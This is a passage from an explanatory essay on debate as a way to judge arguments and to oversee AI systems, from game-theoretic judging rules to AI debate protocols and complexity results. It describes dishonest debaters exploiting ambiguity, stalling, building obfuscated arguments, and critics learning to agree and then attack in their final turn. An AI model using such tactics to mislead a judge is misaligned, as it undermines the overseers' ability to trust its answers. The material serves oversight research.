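If only Alice speaks and any two favourable reports are enough for her to win, the listener makes ten mistakes, one for each way of having exactly two favourable days. The best rule for a single speaker splits the week into two groups, Monday to Wednesday and Thursday to Friday, and requires two favourable reports from the same group. If Alice has three favourable days, at least two must fall in the same group, so she never loses when she should win. She wins wrongly only when she has exactly two favourable days and both fall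 in the same group. This can happen in three ways in the first group and one in the second, so the rule makes four mistakes, an error rate of 12.5 per cent.

Having Alice and Bob each quote one report at the same time is slightly worse, with a minimum of five mistakes in 32 cases, or 15.6 per cent. Glazer and Rubinstein reach this minimum with a rule that Bob wins if he names a day next to Alice's, counting Friday as next to Monday. In ten of the cases, each side has to guess what the other will say and wins half the time, so these cases count as five mistakes.

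The best format lets Alice quote one report and then lets Bob answer with another. It makes three mistakes, an error rate of 9.4 per cent, if the listener uses this rule:

| Alice quotes | Bob wins only if he answers with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Alice wins wrongly if her only favourable days are Monday and Tuesday, because she quotes Monday and Bob can't answer with Tuesday. She also wins wrongly if her only favourable days are Wednesday and Thursday, for the same reason. She loses wrongly if her days are Monday, Wednesday and Friday, because Bob can answer any of them with Tuesday or Thursday. In the other 29 cases, the right channel wins.

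### Why the same reply can win or lose

Under this rule, Wednesday is a winning reply to Tuesday but a losing reply to Monday, even though all five reports are equally informative. The difference makes sense once the listener considers what each debater could have said instead.

Suppose Alice quotes Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday. Bob would have won by quoting Tuesday, so the listener can infer that Tuesday favours Alice. Monday and Tuesday therefore favour Alice, Wednesday favours Bob, and nobody has mentioned Thursday or Friday. Alice has a majority unless both of those days favour Bob, so her channel has a 75 per cent chance of being better.

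Suppose Alice quotes Tuesday and Bob answers with Wednesday. Monday must favour Bob, because otherwise Alice would have quoted it and left him with no winning reply. Thursday and Friday can't both favour Alice, because she could then have won by quoting Thursday. Bob has Monday, Wednesday and at least one of the last two days, so he should win.

The best rule also includes a pair of arguments where neither works as an answer to the other. Alice wins if she quotes Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday, and she also wins if she quotes Wednesday and he answers with Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every rule that makes only three mistakes has at least one such pair. Under such a rule, at most eight of the ten pairs of days can include a day that works as an answer to the other.

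People seem to expect a reply to be close to the argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv to choose a reply to Tuesday's report, and about 69 per cent chose Wednesday over Thursday. In another example, an opponent says education has got worse in Bangkok, while the student has equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 per cent. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of a different group of 62 students chose Brussels.

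A listener may suspect that a debater who skips the obvious reply doesn't have it. Glazer and Rubinstein show that this inference can be part of the best available rule, even though it can look like a rhetorical fallacy. The experiments were small, and they don't show that the students had worked out the inference.

The best rule is hard to put into words, and simpler rules can be less accurate. With the five cities, Glazer and Rubinstein consider a rule that requires a debater to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule leads to seven mistakes, while requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group leads to only four. So if the listener can't use a rule complicated enough to interpret a reply, the reply isn't always worth hearing.

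Announcing the rule also helps the debaters coordinate. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein found that a listener would still want to follow the three-mistake rule after hearing both arguments, provided the debaters use suitable strategies. But the same game has another equilibrium, in which each debater quotes the next favourable day in order and the listener draws inferences from the days skipped. This equilibrium also seems natural, but it leads to seven mistakes. A listener who doesn't announce a rule could end up in either equilibrium.

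Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate with no mistakes. Alice names three days that she says favour her, without proving any of them, and Bob wins only if he proves that one of them favours him. If Alice has a majority, she can name three days that do favour her, and Bob can't refute her. If she doesn't, at least one of the days she names favours Bob, and he can prove it. The listener needs to see at most one proof. This works because Alice is allowed to make claims she can't support, and Bob knows which ones are false.

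### Ranking the arguments at random

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) generalises the problem beyond five considerations. Its model lists possible scenarios with known probabilities. Each scenario fixes which arguments each side can make and which side the judge would want to win. The judge publishes a policy that gives each side's chance of winning for every pair of arguments, and the two sides then choose their arguments simultaneously. When the two sides look alike beforehand, a policy's error is the probability that the wrong side wins.

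Calculating the error of a given policy takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description. But deciding whether any policy has zero error is NP-complete: a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Heckett and Conitzer show this by translating logic puzzles into debates. A debate has an error-free policy exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for debates would also solve the puzzles quickly.

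Their main example shows that a judge can do very well without finding the best policy. A politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage were usually followed by higher or lower productivity. Two economists who want opposite policies know all 40 cases. Of these, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. The politician can check only a few examples, and either economist can easily supply that many.

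The politician can use a criterion that has nothing to do with the merits, such as preferring countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to have an example that fits. In a thorough version, the politician publishes a random ranking of every possible submission and favours whichever economist submits the higher-ranked one. Each economist then submits the highest-ranked option they have.

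Suppose the side that should win has 32 examples, the side that should lose has 8, and every possible submission is equally likely to rank highest. If a submission is one example, the side that should lose wins 8/40, or 20 per cent, of the time. If a submission is a set of four examples, the side with 32 can form 35,960 sets and the side with 8 can form only 70, so the side that should lose wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.2 per cent.

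When the politician checks eight examples instead of two, the error rate falls by a factor of about a hundred. Asking for sets multiplies the advantage of having more evidence. This works only if the politician ranks whole sets. If the politician ranked individual examples and looked only at the best one in each set, the wrong side would still win 20 per cent of the time.

The improvement is smaller when the evidence is more evenly balanced. If one side has 22 examples and the other has 18, the wrong side wins 45 per cent of the time with one example each. With four each, there are 7,315 possible sets of examples for the first side and 3,060 for the second, and the wrong side still wins about 29 per cent of the time.

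### When the debaters know each other's options

The random ranking works even if neither economist knows what the other could submit. If they do know, Heckett and Conitzer can reduce the error further, to at most 0.0035 per cent in the same example. The politician "highlights" each possible set with a probability of about 0.0045. A highlighted set always beats an unhighlighted one, and a coin toss decides in advance which of any two highlighted sets wins.

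The side with 35,960 sets can expect about 162 highlighted ones, while the side with 70 can expect about 0.3. The weaker side therefore usually has none and loses. If it has one, the stronger side needs only one set that beats it, and at least one of its 162 almost certainly won the coin toss. But the stronger side has to know which set its opponent has to choose one that beats it.

Suppose the right side always has at least *m* possible arguments and the wrong side at most *n*. When both sides know each other's options, the achievable error falls faster than one divided by any polynomial in *m*/*n*. Without that knowledge, the random ranking has an error of at most *n*/(*m* + *n*), but Heckett and Conitzer constructed games in which no policy has an error below *n*/(2*m*).

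Having more arguments can hurt the right side when information is private. In one example, the wrong side holds rock, paper or scissors, and the right side holds only the one that beats it. A judge who follows the usual rules of the game never makes a mistake. If the right side holds all three instead, it can no longer infer its opponent's option from its own, so it doesn't know which to play. Every judging policy then has an error of at least one in six.

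### When does the honest debater win?

A judge may also use a fixed rule that wasn't designed for the particular question, such as believing whatever the evidence shown so far makes most likely. Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse this case in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their "feature debate", the answer to a question depends on features of the world, and each argument truthfully reveals one feature. The debaters choose their answers, then take turns revealing features. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores why the debaters chose it. Each debater is scored on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is.

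If each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature, the judge reaches the correct answer, because an honest debater can show everything alone. With even one more relevant feature than a debater can reveal, the worst-case error is as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

Some questions are much harder to argue from one side than the other. Suppose the question is whether a product passed all ten of its safety tests, and it did. The judge initially thinks each test was equally likely to be a pass or a fail. An honest debater with six turns can show six passes, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the other four were all passes at (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent, and favours the wrong answer. But if any test had failed, the opponent could have won by revealing it. A judge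 who noticed that the opponent had not done so would conclude that the product passed them all.

Other questions keep the judge uncertain until the end. If the question is whether the number of passed tests is odd, the judge is as uncertain after nine results as before the first. A judge with different starting beliefs can switch from confidence in one answer to confidence in the opposite answer after every turn.

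A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that seems fatal to the honest debater's case. The honest debater then has to spend a turn showing that an equally unlikely fact solves it. If each problem takes several turns to explain away, the honest debater runs out of time first.

Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order of speakers to detect such failures. If the last speaker has a large advantage, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, so the judge can add up their strengths in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The right side has 20 arguments worth one unit each, and the wrong side has three worth two units each. If each side gets three turns, with one argument per turn, the wrong side wins by six units to three, whoever speaks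 first. If the judge heard every argument, the right side would win by 20 to six.

### The assumptions behind these results

All of these results depend on limits to lying. Glazer and Rubinstein allow false claims only in the error-free format, where the opponent can disprove them. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, an economist who submits a false example loses immediately. Kovařík and Carey exclude lies because an opponent could point one out and the judge could test it. If a judge can't recognise a false example, the economist with only 8 real examples can invent whichever set ranks highest, and the ranking no longer favours the side with more evidence.

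The judge must also keep to the announced rule. A politician who has promised to follow a random ranking may have to reject the more convincing set of examples, and economists who expect the politician to break that promise will submit their most impressive examples instead. In long debates, the judge also sees only what the debaters said. Heckett and Conitzer note that a rule therefore can't reward a debater for how it would have answered a move that its opponent never made. Their framework can represent a debate of several rounds by treating each debater's complete plan as one argument, but a judge who sees only the transcript can't enforce every policy over those plans.

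Finally, the judge needs reasonably accurate beliefs about what arguments and evidence the debaters are likely to have. The random ranking requires fairly little knowledge, since a judge can use it without knowing that the numbers are 32 and 8, but it still favours the wrong side whenever that side has more arguments that pass the judge's checks. Interpreting silence requires more knowledge. In the dispute over the debt, the judge was right 95 per cent of the time by ruling against Alice when neither side had proof. If the judge has mixed up the parties, and Alice is the one who finds proof only 10 per cent of the time, the same rule is right only 55 per cent of the time.

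## What instructions have AI debate designers given the judge?

Glazer and Rubinstein could list the winning reply to every argument because their debaters had only five arguments to choose from. Nobody can write such a list for debates in ordinary language, so designers of AI debate have written general instructions instead. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing".

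### The 2018 rules

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit or one resigns because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so a debater gains from informing the judge only if the information helps it win.

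The debate continues even after the judge feels sure of the answer, because another reply may still change the judge's mind, as the passport objection changed the traveller's.

Debaters also have to stick to one line of argument. If Alice responded to "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, even if Hawaii would make the best holiday. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They designed it for fully trained debaters, who should open with their best answer. The rule keeps debates short, since the judge follows a single path through the possible arguments. They compare this to watching a game of Go between two experts. A novice can't tell whether a move is good, but can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

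The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If a lie takes one sentence and its refutation takes ten, a five-sentence limit favours the liar. Telling the judge to reward useful truths doesn't help if the judge can't recognise them.

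### The 2020 exchange on judging

In 2020, Abram Demski (posting as abramdemski) asked how a judge should apply this instruction. Demski wanted a policy that would give useful feedback while debaters were still bad at debating, favour truthful debaters once training was complete, and be something people would actually follow at both stages.

Demski's test case was a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and has to settle a dispute about the sum of a long list. Suppose the list is 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8, 5. Alice correctly says the total is 44. Bob says it is 46, because the first four numbers add up to 23 and so do the last four. The judge can confirm that 23 + 23 = 46 but can't check either subtotal. If Alice disputes the second subtotal, Bob has to split it into 8 (for 6 + 2) and 15 (for 8 + 5), and the judge can see that 8 + 5 is 13, not 15. One such challenge is enough for a list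 of eight numbers, and eight challenges are enough for a list of 1,024. The judging policy has to give both debaters a reason to argue this way.

**Report your honest opinion.** The simplest policy is to vote for the answer that seems most likely to be right. Vanessa Kosoy defended this policy. Its advantage is that judges never have to vote against their beliefs. A debater who can fully explain a correct answer should win.

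Demski objected that this policy gives little feedback early in training. Catching Bob in a lie about a subtotal doesn't show that Alice's total is right, so if both debaters are unreliable, an honest judge has little reason to reward her for catching him. Late in training, if the debater who answers first has usually found the best answer, the judge may learn to trust that debater and dismiss the other's objections as lies.

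Kosoy suggested that the debaters could first learn from human debates, and that assigning them sides on a yes-or-no question would give the judge no reason to trust one side in advance. Demski agreed that assigned sides greatly reduced the problem. However, Kosoy meant answers that the debaters can explain to the judge in full, whereas Demski wanted debate to work for answers whose full justification is too long for the judge to read.

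**Let unanswered claims stand.** Under a rule Demski associates with school debate, the judge accepts any claim the other side leaves unanswered. This would let the judge accept a subtotal without checking it, and it gives debaters a strong reason to respond to each other. But Demski rejected the rule because it also rewards whoever speaks last. Unlike a WUDC judge, a weak judge often can't estimate how a late argument would have fared against a reply. Demski later suggested ending debates at random. If every statement has, for example, a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, debaters can't save an indefensible claim for the end.

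Demski also considered a rule under which the first debater to say something recognisably false loses, and the judge gives an honest opinion if neither does. This punishes lies directly, but it also encourages debaters to say as little as possible. In an invented dialogue, one debater says a total is 92 and refuses to explain. The other says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41. The first debater wins because the judge trusts first speakers more and because it gave its opponent no explanation to attack.

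**Infer more from silence when more time remains.** Paul Christiano proposed that the judge's trust in an unchallenged claim should depend on how much longer the debate could have lasted. If *N* rounds remained, the judge should assume that the speaker could have defended the claim for *N* rounds. If none remained, the judge should rely on their own best guess. Alice's silence about Bob's second subtotal is therefore informative only if she still had a round in which to dispute it.

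When a debater disputes a claim, the two sides spend the remaining rounds on that claim, and the judge decides the whole debate on the result. Christiano argued that this gives debaters a reason to explain their answers, because a justified answer beats an unjustified one unless the opponent challenges the justification. The policy also limits the advantage of speaking last, since the judge gives little credit to late claims that aren't obvious.

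Its main weakness is that how much silence tells the judge depends on the debaters' skill. Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss errors they could have exposed. Even at the end of training, the judge can infer from silence only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. Christiano called it an open research question how much a judge can infer from the fact that a claim could survive *N* rounds.

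Kosoy's other proposal is to reward each debater with its own probability minus its opponent's, which changes the reward but not the judge's reasoning. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, the rewards are only 0.02 and −0.02, whereas a simple verdict would give one side a complete win. If both debaters give the same answer, both get zero, so neither has to defend a worse answer just to be different.

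Demski saw those zeros as a problem, because two copies of the same model may agree from the start of training, long before their answers are good. Kosoy replied that a debater can still score more by trying other answers. But Kosoy conceded that debaters have no reason to criticise an answer they share, and that a judge who gets used to good answers might stop scrutinising them. The judge also needs a way to arrive at the two probabilities, so this reward has to be combined with one of the other policies.

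### Pinning down an evasive debater

Some of these proposals drew on experience with human debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which one debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other defended a wrong one. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

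The researchers began with free-form debates in which the two sides alternated statements of up to 350 characters. These didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether an iceberg of uneven density would change the answer, and the dishonest one asked what "density varying" meant and then raised a new question. Dishonest debaters also gained an advantage by breaking the problem down first, in a misleading way, because the honest side then spent its time attacking their framework instead of presenting its own case.

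Barnes and colleagues responded with a structured format:

1. Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four short claims, using no more than 250 characters in total.
2. Both then object to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or disputes every objection it receives.
4. One disputed objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. When no disputed objections remain, or the debate reaches a limit on the number of rounds, the judge decides the last round, and its winner wins the debate.

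As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue.

In this format, judges only decide whether one narrow claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added. They read earlier rounds just to understand what the claim means. They no longer have to remember who dodged which question or weigh two complete cases against each other.

Judges were also told to assume that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful. A proven lie therefore settles the debate, and judges can accept anything both sides agree on. The assumption will often be false during training, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the best strategy, provided that honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. However, they worried that a judge who reliably favours only complete honesty might not reward a debater for lying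 less, which could make honesty hard to learn gradually.

Judges still have to interpret concessions. Barnes and colleagues told judges that if a debate ended early, they should assume they would probably have accepted any objection a debater had conceded. The researchers were fairly sure that this assumption was wrong. Suppose an honest debater has an 80 per cent chance of defeating a bad objection, but an 85 per cent chance of winning the debate if she concedes it. She should concede, and the judge will then treat the bad objection as sound.

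Deciding the whole debate on the last round also lets a debater with an indefensible main claim win by prevailing in a narrow side dispute. In the 2020 exchange, Christiano described newer rules under which the debaters return to the original question after settling the side dispute. They can then make new arguments or concede, and a debater whose main claim was indefensible is eventually penalized.

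### True claims that mislead

Recursion into a single claim fails when every claim is true but the argument as a whole is misleading. Suppose Bob says that Bali would be a cheaper holiday than Alaska because its hotels and restaurants cost less. Alice can't dispute either claim, but the flights to Bali cost more than the traveller would save.

Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. Alice can dispute Bob's answer to that question and bring up the flights. The judge no longer has to notice the omission without help, but must consider several claims together, which is the kind of broad judgement that recursion was meant to avoid. This is still easier than weighing a whole debate, because each round contains only a few short claims.

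Barnes and Christiano also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, which can be unclear even when the facts are known. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false, given that France has no king. Under the new rules, when a debater answers a question, the opponent can offer a different answer, and the judge picks the better one. A judge can prefer "France has no king" without settling the dispute. The judge still has to decide what makes an answer better, for instance when one is more precise and the other more useful.

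### Cross-examining a saved copy

Short claims leave room for ambiguity. In the iceberg debates, a dishonest debater argued that "the displacement of the iceberg" increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, and it doesn't. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and honest debaters couldn't reliably explain the trick within the character limit.

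Barnes and colleagues show how cross-examination exposes this tactic in a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater, here called Bob, says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. He supports this with two claims:

- There are three primes between 0 and 5, which are 2, 3 and 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10, which are 5 and 7.

Each claim is true if its range includes 5, but Bob has counted 5 twice. If Alice disputes the second claim, Bob can say that "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If she instead objects that the ranges overlap, he can say that the second range starts just after 5.

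The rules therefore require saving a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. Alice can question the copy of Bob saved just after he made the two claims. That copy doesn't know how she plans to attack them. She asks it what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "less than", "greater than" and "equal to".

If the copy says "greater than 5 and up to 10", Alice disputes the second claim, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy includes 5 in the range, the second claim is true, so she asks whether "between 0 and 5" also includes 5. If both ranges include 5, she objects that Bob can't add the two counts, because that counts 5 twice. If only the second range includes it, his first claim is false, because the first range contains only the primes 2 and 3. If Bob then contradicts the copy's answers, she can quote them to the judge.

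Bob could try to avoid committing to one meaning by having his copies answer at random. But the rules let Alice ask perhaps ten separate copies the same question and show the judge whichever answers she likes. If each copy chose between the two meanings at random, all ten would agree only about once in 500 attempts.

The judge no longer has to guess what Bob meant, but must still decide whether two answers really conflict, and whether a refusal to answer is evasive or a fair response to a bad question. One reader of the write-up pointed out that even honest debaters may give conflicting answers if a question is obscure enough. Barnes and colleagues also worried that the rule could destabilise training, because it rewards a debater for coordinating with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. They suspected that this game has no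 equilibrium.

Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers proposed substitutes. In one, the debaters go back to an earlier round whenever a cross-examination answer surprises the questioner. In another, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room. If one debater, Alice, suspects that the other, Bob, has changed his meaning, Bob's teammate sees only the debate up to the original statement and answers the same question. Alice's teammate then tries to tell the two answers apart, and Alice's team wins if the guess is right. The researchers hadn't tested this version, and readers of the write-up noticed that a team that expects to lose can demand the test and win half the time by guessing.

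### Paying to continue

The structured format needs a way to choose which dispute to pursue. If the choice passes randomly between the debaters, a dishonest debater can ask the same question on each of its turns, and the debate may never reach a claim the judge can assess.

Barnes and Christiano had debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next dispute. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses. If both are, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

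If a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth 0, and each choice deducts 0.05, a debater should continue only when the next round would raise their chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points. Asking a question again after the opponent has answered it rarely does that, and 20 repetitions would deduct a full point, as much as a win is worth. The judge no longer has to decide when a line of argument has become pointless, but still has to rule on whatever remains in dispute when neither side continues. The designer has to set the deduction carefully, because a large one would stop honest debaters from pursuing small errors.

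Barnes and Christiano also scored stated probabilities to discourage overconfidence. None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

### What recent protocols kept

Designers have since trained and tested language models under much simpler rules. One such protocol comes from *Research update*, a July 2026 progress report by two researchers in the MATS research programme. The table compares it with the earlier rules and two other protocols from 2026.

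| Rules | Order of play | What the judge decides | Who gains from the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Two debaters state answers, then take turns | Who said the most useful true thing | The winner, at the loser's expense |
| Barnes and colleagues | Both debaters write claims and objections simultaneously | Whether the last disputed claim is better with the objection added | The winner of the last round |
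| Elasky and colleagues | A proposer answers, a critic agrees or disagrees, and both then speak simultaneously | Whether the proposer's answer is correct | Both sides can win or lose |
| Kenton and colleagues | A solver answers, a critic responds, and the solver may reply | Whether the solver's final answer is correct | The solver gets the share of eight votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest |
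| *Research update* | A proposer answers and a critic responds; a longer version adds one more turn each | Whether the proposal is valid | The proposer or the critic, at the other's expense |

The three recent protocols also give the judge a narrow question, but they do it by having the debate cover a single answer from the start. None of them uses payments, recursion into subclaims or cross-examination of saved copies. *Research update* explains that debaters who were free to choose their own answers often gave essentially the same one, as Demski had feared, and then either agreed or argued about irrelevant details. Debating a single proposal avoids this because the critic always has something to discuss.

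Letting one side speak last is still a problem. In both versions described in *Research update*, the critic speaks last and always gains if the judge rejects the proposal. In the longer version, critics learned to agree with a proposal at first and attack it in their final turn. The researchers suggest having both sides submit their final statements simultaneously, much as Barnes and colleagues did with written arguments, and penalising the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) proposes borrowing existing rules from competitive formats to counter this kind of gaming.

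Kenton and colleagues tell the judge to assess the solver's final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. A weak judge may have to rely on the reasoning anyway. In one of their examples, the solver had to find the minimum value of an algebraic expression and assumed a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic objected that it couldn't. The judge confirmed the objection, tried and failed to find the true minimum, and ruled against the solver because a crucial step was wrong. The solver's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so the verdict was right. But a flawed step can also lead to a correct answer, and a judge who reasons this way would reject it.

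Kenton and colleagues also tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In one, they told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. In the other, they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. They rewarded the critic in the same way in both cases, so a critic that confirmed a correct solution was likely to lose.

Every recent protocol still needs a competent judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe. It assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that people judge.

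The wording of the instructions can also affect a model judge's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues gave judges of programming solutions four special instructions:

- Work through an example before giving a verdict.
- Treat the proposer's defence of its answer as biased.
- Reject an answer only if a specific input makes it fail.
- When in doubt, lean towards accepting the answer.

The researchers then looked at debates in which the critic agreed with a correct answer but the judge rejected it. The judge often invented a counterexample, sometimes through an arithmetic mistake. A demand for specific evidence had apparently encouraged it to make some up. Under the 2019 instructions, the judge would have accepted a point both debaters agreed on.

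Elasky and colleagues reran the judging without the four instructions. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers and equals 1 for a perfect judge.

| Judge | Format | With the instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
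| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

Removing the instructions helped the Qwen judge considerably when it was given only one side's arguments, but made almost no difference when it was also given a critic's. The same change made OpenAI's gpt-oss judge worse at judging debates. Part of that drop may come from formatting, because the instructions had apparently also helped this judge lay out its verdicts correctly. Without them, the share of its debate verdicts that the researchers' software could read fell from over 99 per cent to 87 per cent.

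## How much of a debate must the judge check?

Judges in recent experiments read the whole debate. No judge could do that if the debaters' work ran to millions of steps, so theorists have asked how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict.

The theory of AI debate starts from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. Suppose a colour-blind woman wants to know whether two balls differ in colour. She shows them to a friend, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks him whether she did. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So 20 correct answers would make her almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself. A debate adds a second prover who argues the opposite.

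### What a debate can settle in principle

Irving and colleagues compared what a judge can settle with and without a debate. They limited the judge's time to a polynomial in the length *n* of the question, such as *n*² or *n*³, which rules out anything that takes 2ⁿ steps. Without a debate, such a judge can settle the problems in the class NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof short enough to check. With two debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in *n*, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

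Taking turns makes this possible. Say Alice claims that a program will reach the answer "yes" after 1,024 steps, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice writes down what the memory contains after step 512. If her original claim is false, she must now be wrong about the first half of the run or the second. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice writes down what the memory contains at its midpoint, and they continue. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice's original claim is true, she can give the correct memory contents every time, so Bob never has a false step to show the judge.

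Doubling the length of the run adds only one round. A program with *s* bits of memory has 2ˢ possible memory states, so it can't run for more than 2ˢ steps without repeating a state, and about *s* rounds are enough. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because Alice may have to know the program's memory state at the midpoint of an extremely long run, and Bob has to know which half is wrong.

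A theorem from 1992 shows that a single prover can also convince a judge of anything in PSPACE. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* why safety researchers still wanted a second prover. The single-prover method needs a full mathematical description of the computation, which isn't available when some steps depend on human judgement, such as deciding whether each clause of a contract is acceptable. Researchers have to treat that judgement as a black box, because they can ask a person for an answer but can't inspect how the person reached it. The halving method still works here because the judge can ask a person about the one step in dispute.

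### Reading 23 bits

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly. The count includes bits from both the question and the transcript.

In their main method, one side writes out a computation and the other can point to a single faulty step. The computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice's claim is false, she must either get at least one gate wrong or write an output of 1, and Bob can point to either error.

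The judge reads the gate's name, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs. In a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, a gate's name takes 20 bits. The judge therefore reads at most 20 + 3 = 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long.

The same method shortens other debates. Alice can write out the working that leads to the verdict, and Bob can point to a mistake in it, so the judge doesn't have to read the debate and work out the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*. With a small technical extension, they also prove the converse: the problems a judge can settle by reading this little are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed string of extra information for each length of question.

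No method can do much better. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each based on the values of the previous ones, could only ever look at about a thousand different positions. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge therefore has to read about 20 bits. Choosing at random which bits to read saves at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. This is somewhat too strong, because their theorem allows any fixed multiple of log *n* queries. If the number of gates in the circuit is the square of the question's length, their method reads up to 43 bits. That is still very little, but only the judge saves work, since Alice has to write out the entire computation and Bob has to find the mistake.

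### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, one that both sides know is wrong even though neither can locate the flaw.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that such a number isn't prime, but nobody has published an efficient way to find its factors. Alice, arguing dishonestly that the number is prime, picks a smaller number *X* and claims that no prime factor is below *X* and that none is above it except the number itself. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. But he has no known efficient way to tell which, because he could use it repeatedly to narrow the range until he found a factor.

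Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob is dishonest. Alice argues that the number is not prime because it fails a primality test, and she gives a long proof that the test is reliable. Bob replies that the proof must contain a mistake, though he doesn't know where.

Whether or not Alice is honest, the judge sees a long argument from her and an objection from Bob, who insists that it has a flaw he can't find. Every step is correct if Alice is honest, but almost every step is also correct if she is dishonest, because very few of the ranges she lists contain a factor. To tell the two cases apart, the judge would have to check so many steps that there would be little point in holding a debate.

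Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, since Alice could explain to the judge that mistakes in a proof of this kind are much easier to find than factors. They had more trouble with their physics puzzles, because they could build such an argument for every question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues for it, uses it to support her answer, and repeats. If her answer is wrong, she soon has a collection of plausible false claims to build on.

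Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. One that Barnes and Christiano mapped had about 30 steps when it was less than half finished. If an argument has 60 steps that must all hold, and the judge is independently 99 per cent sure of each, the judge should be only about 55 per cent sure of the conclusion. A dishonest opponent can therefore sound reasonable when saying there is probably a mistake somewhere.

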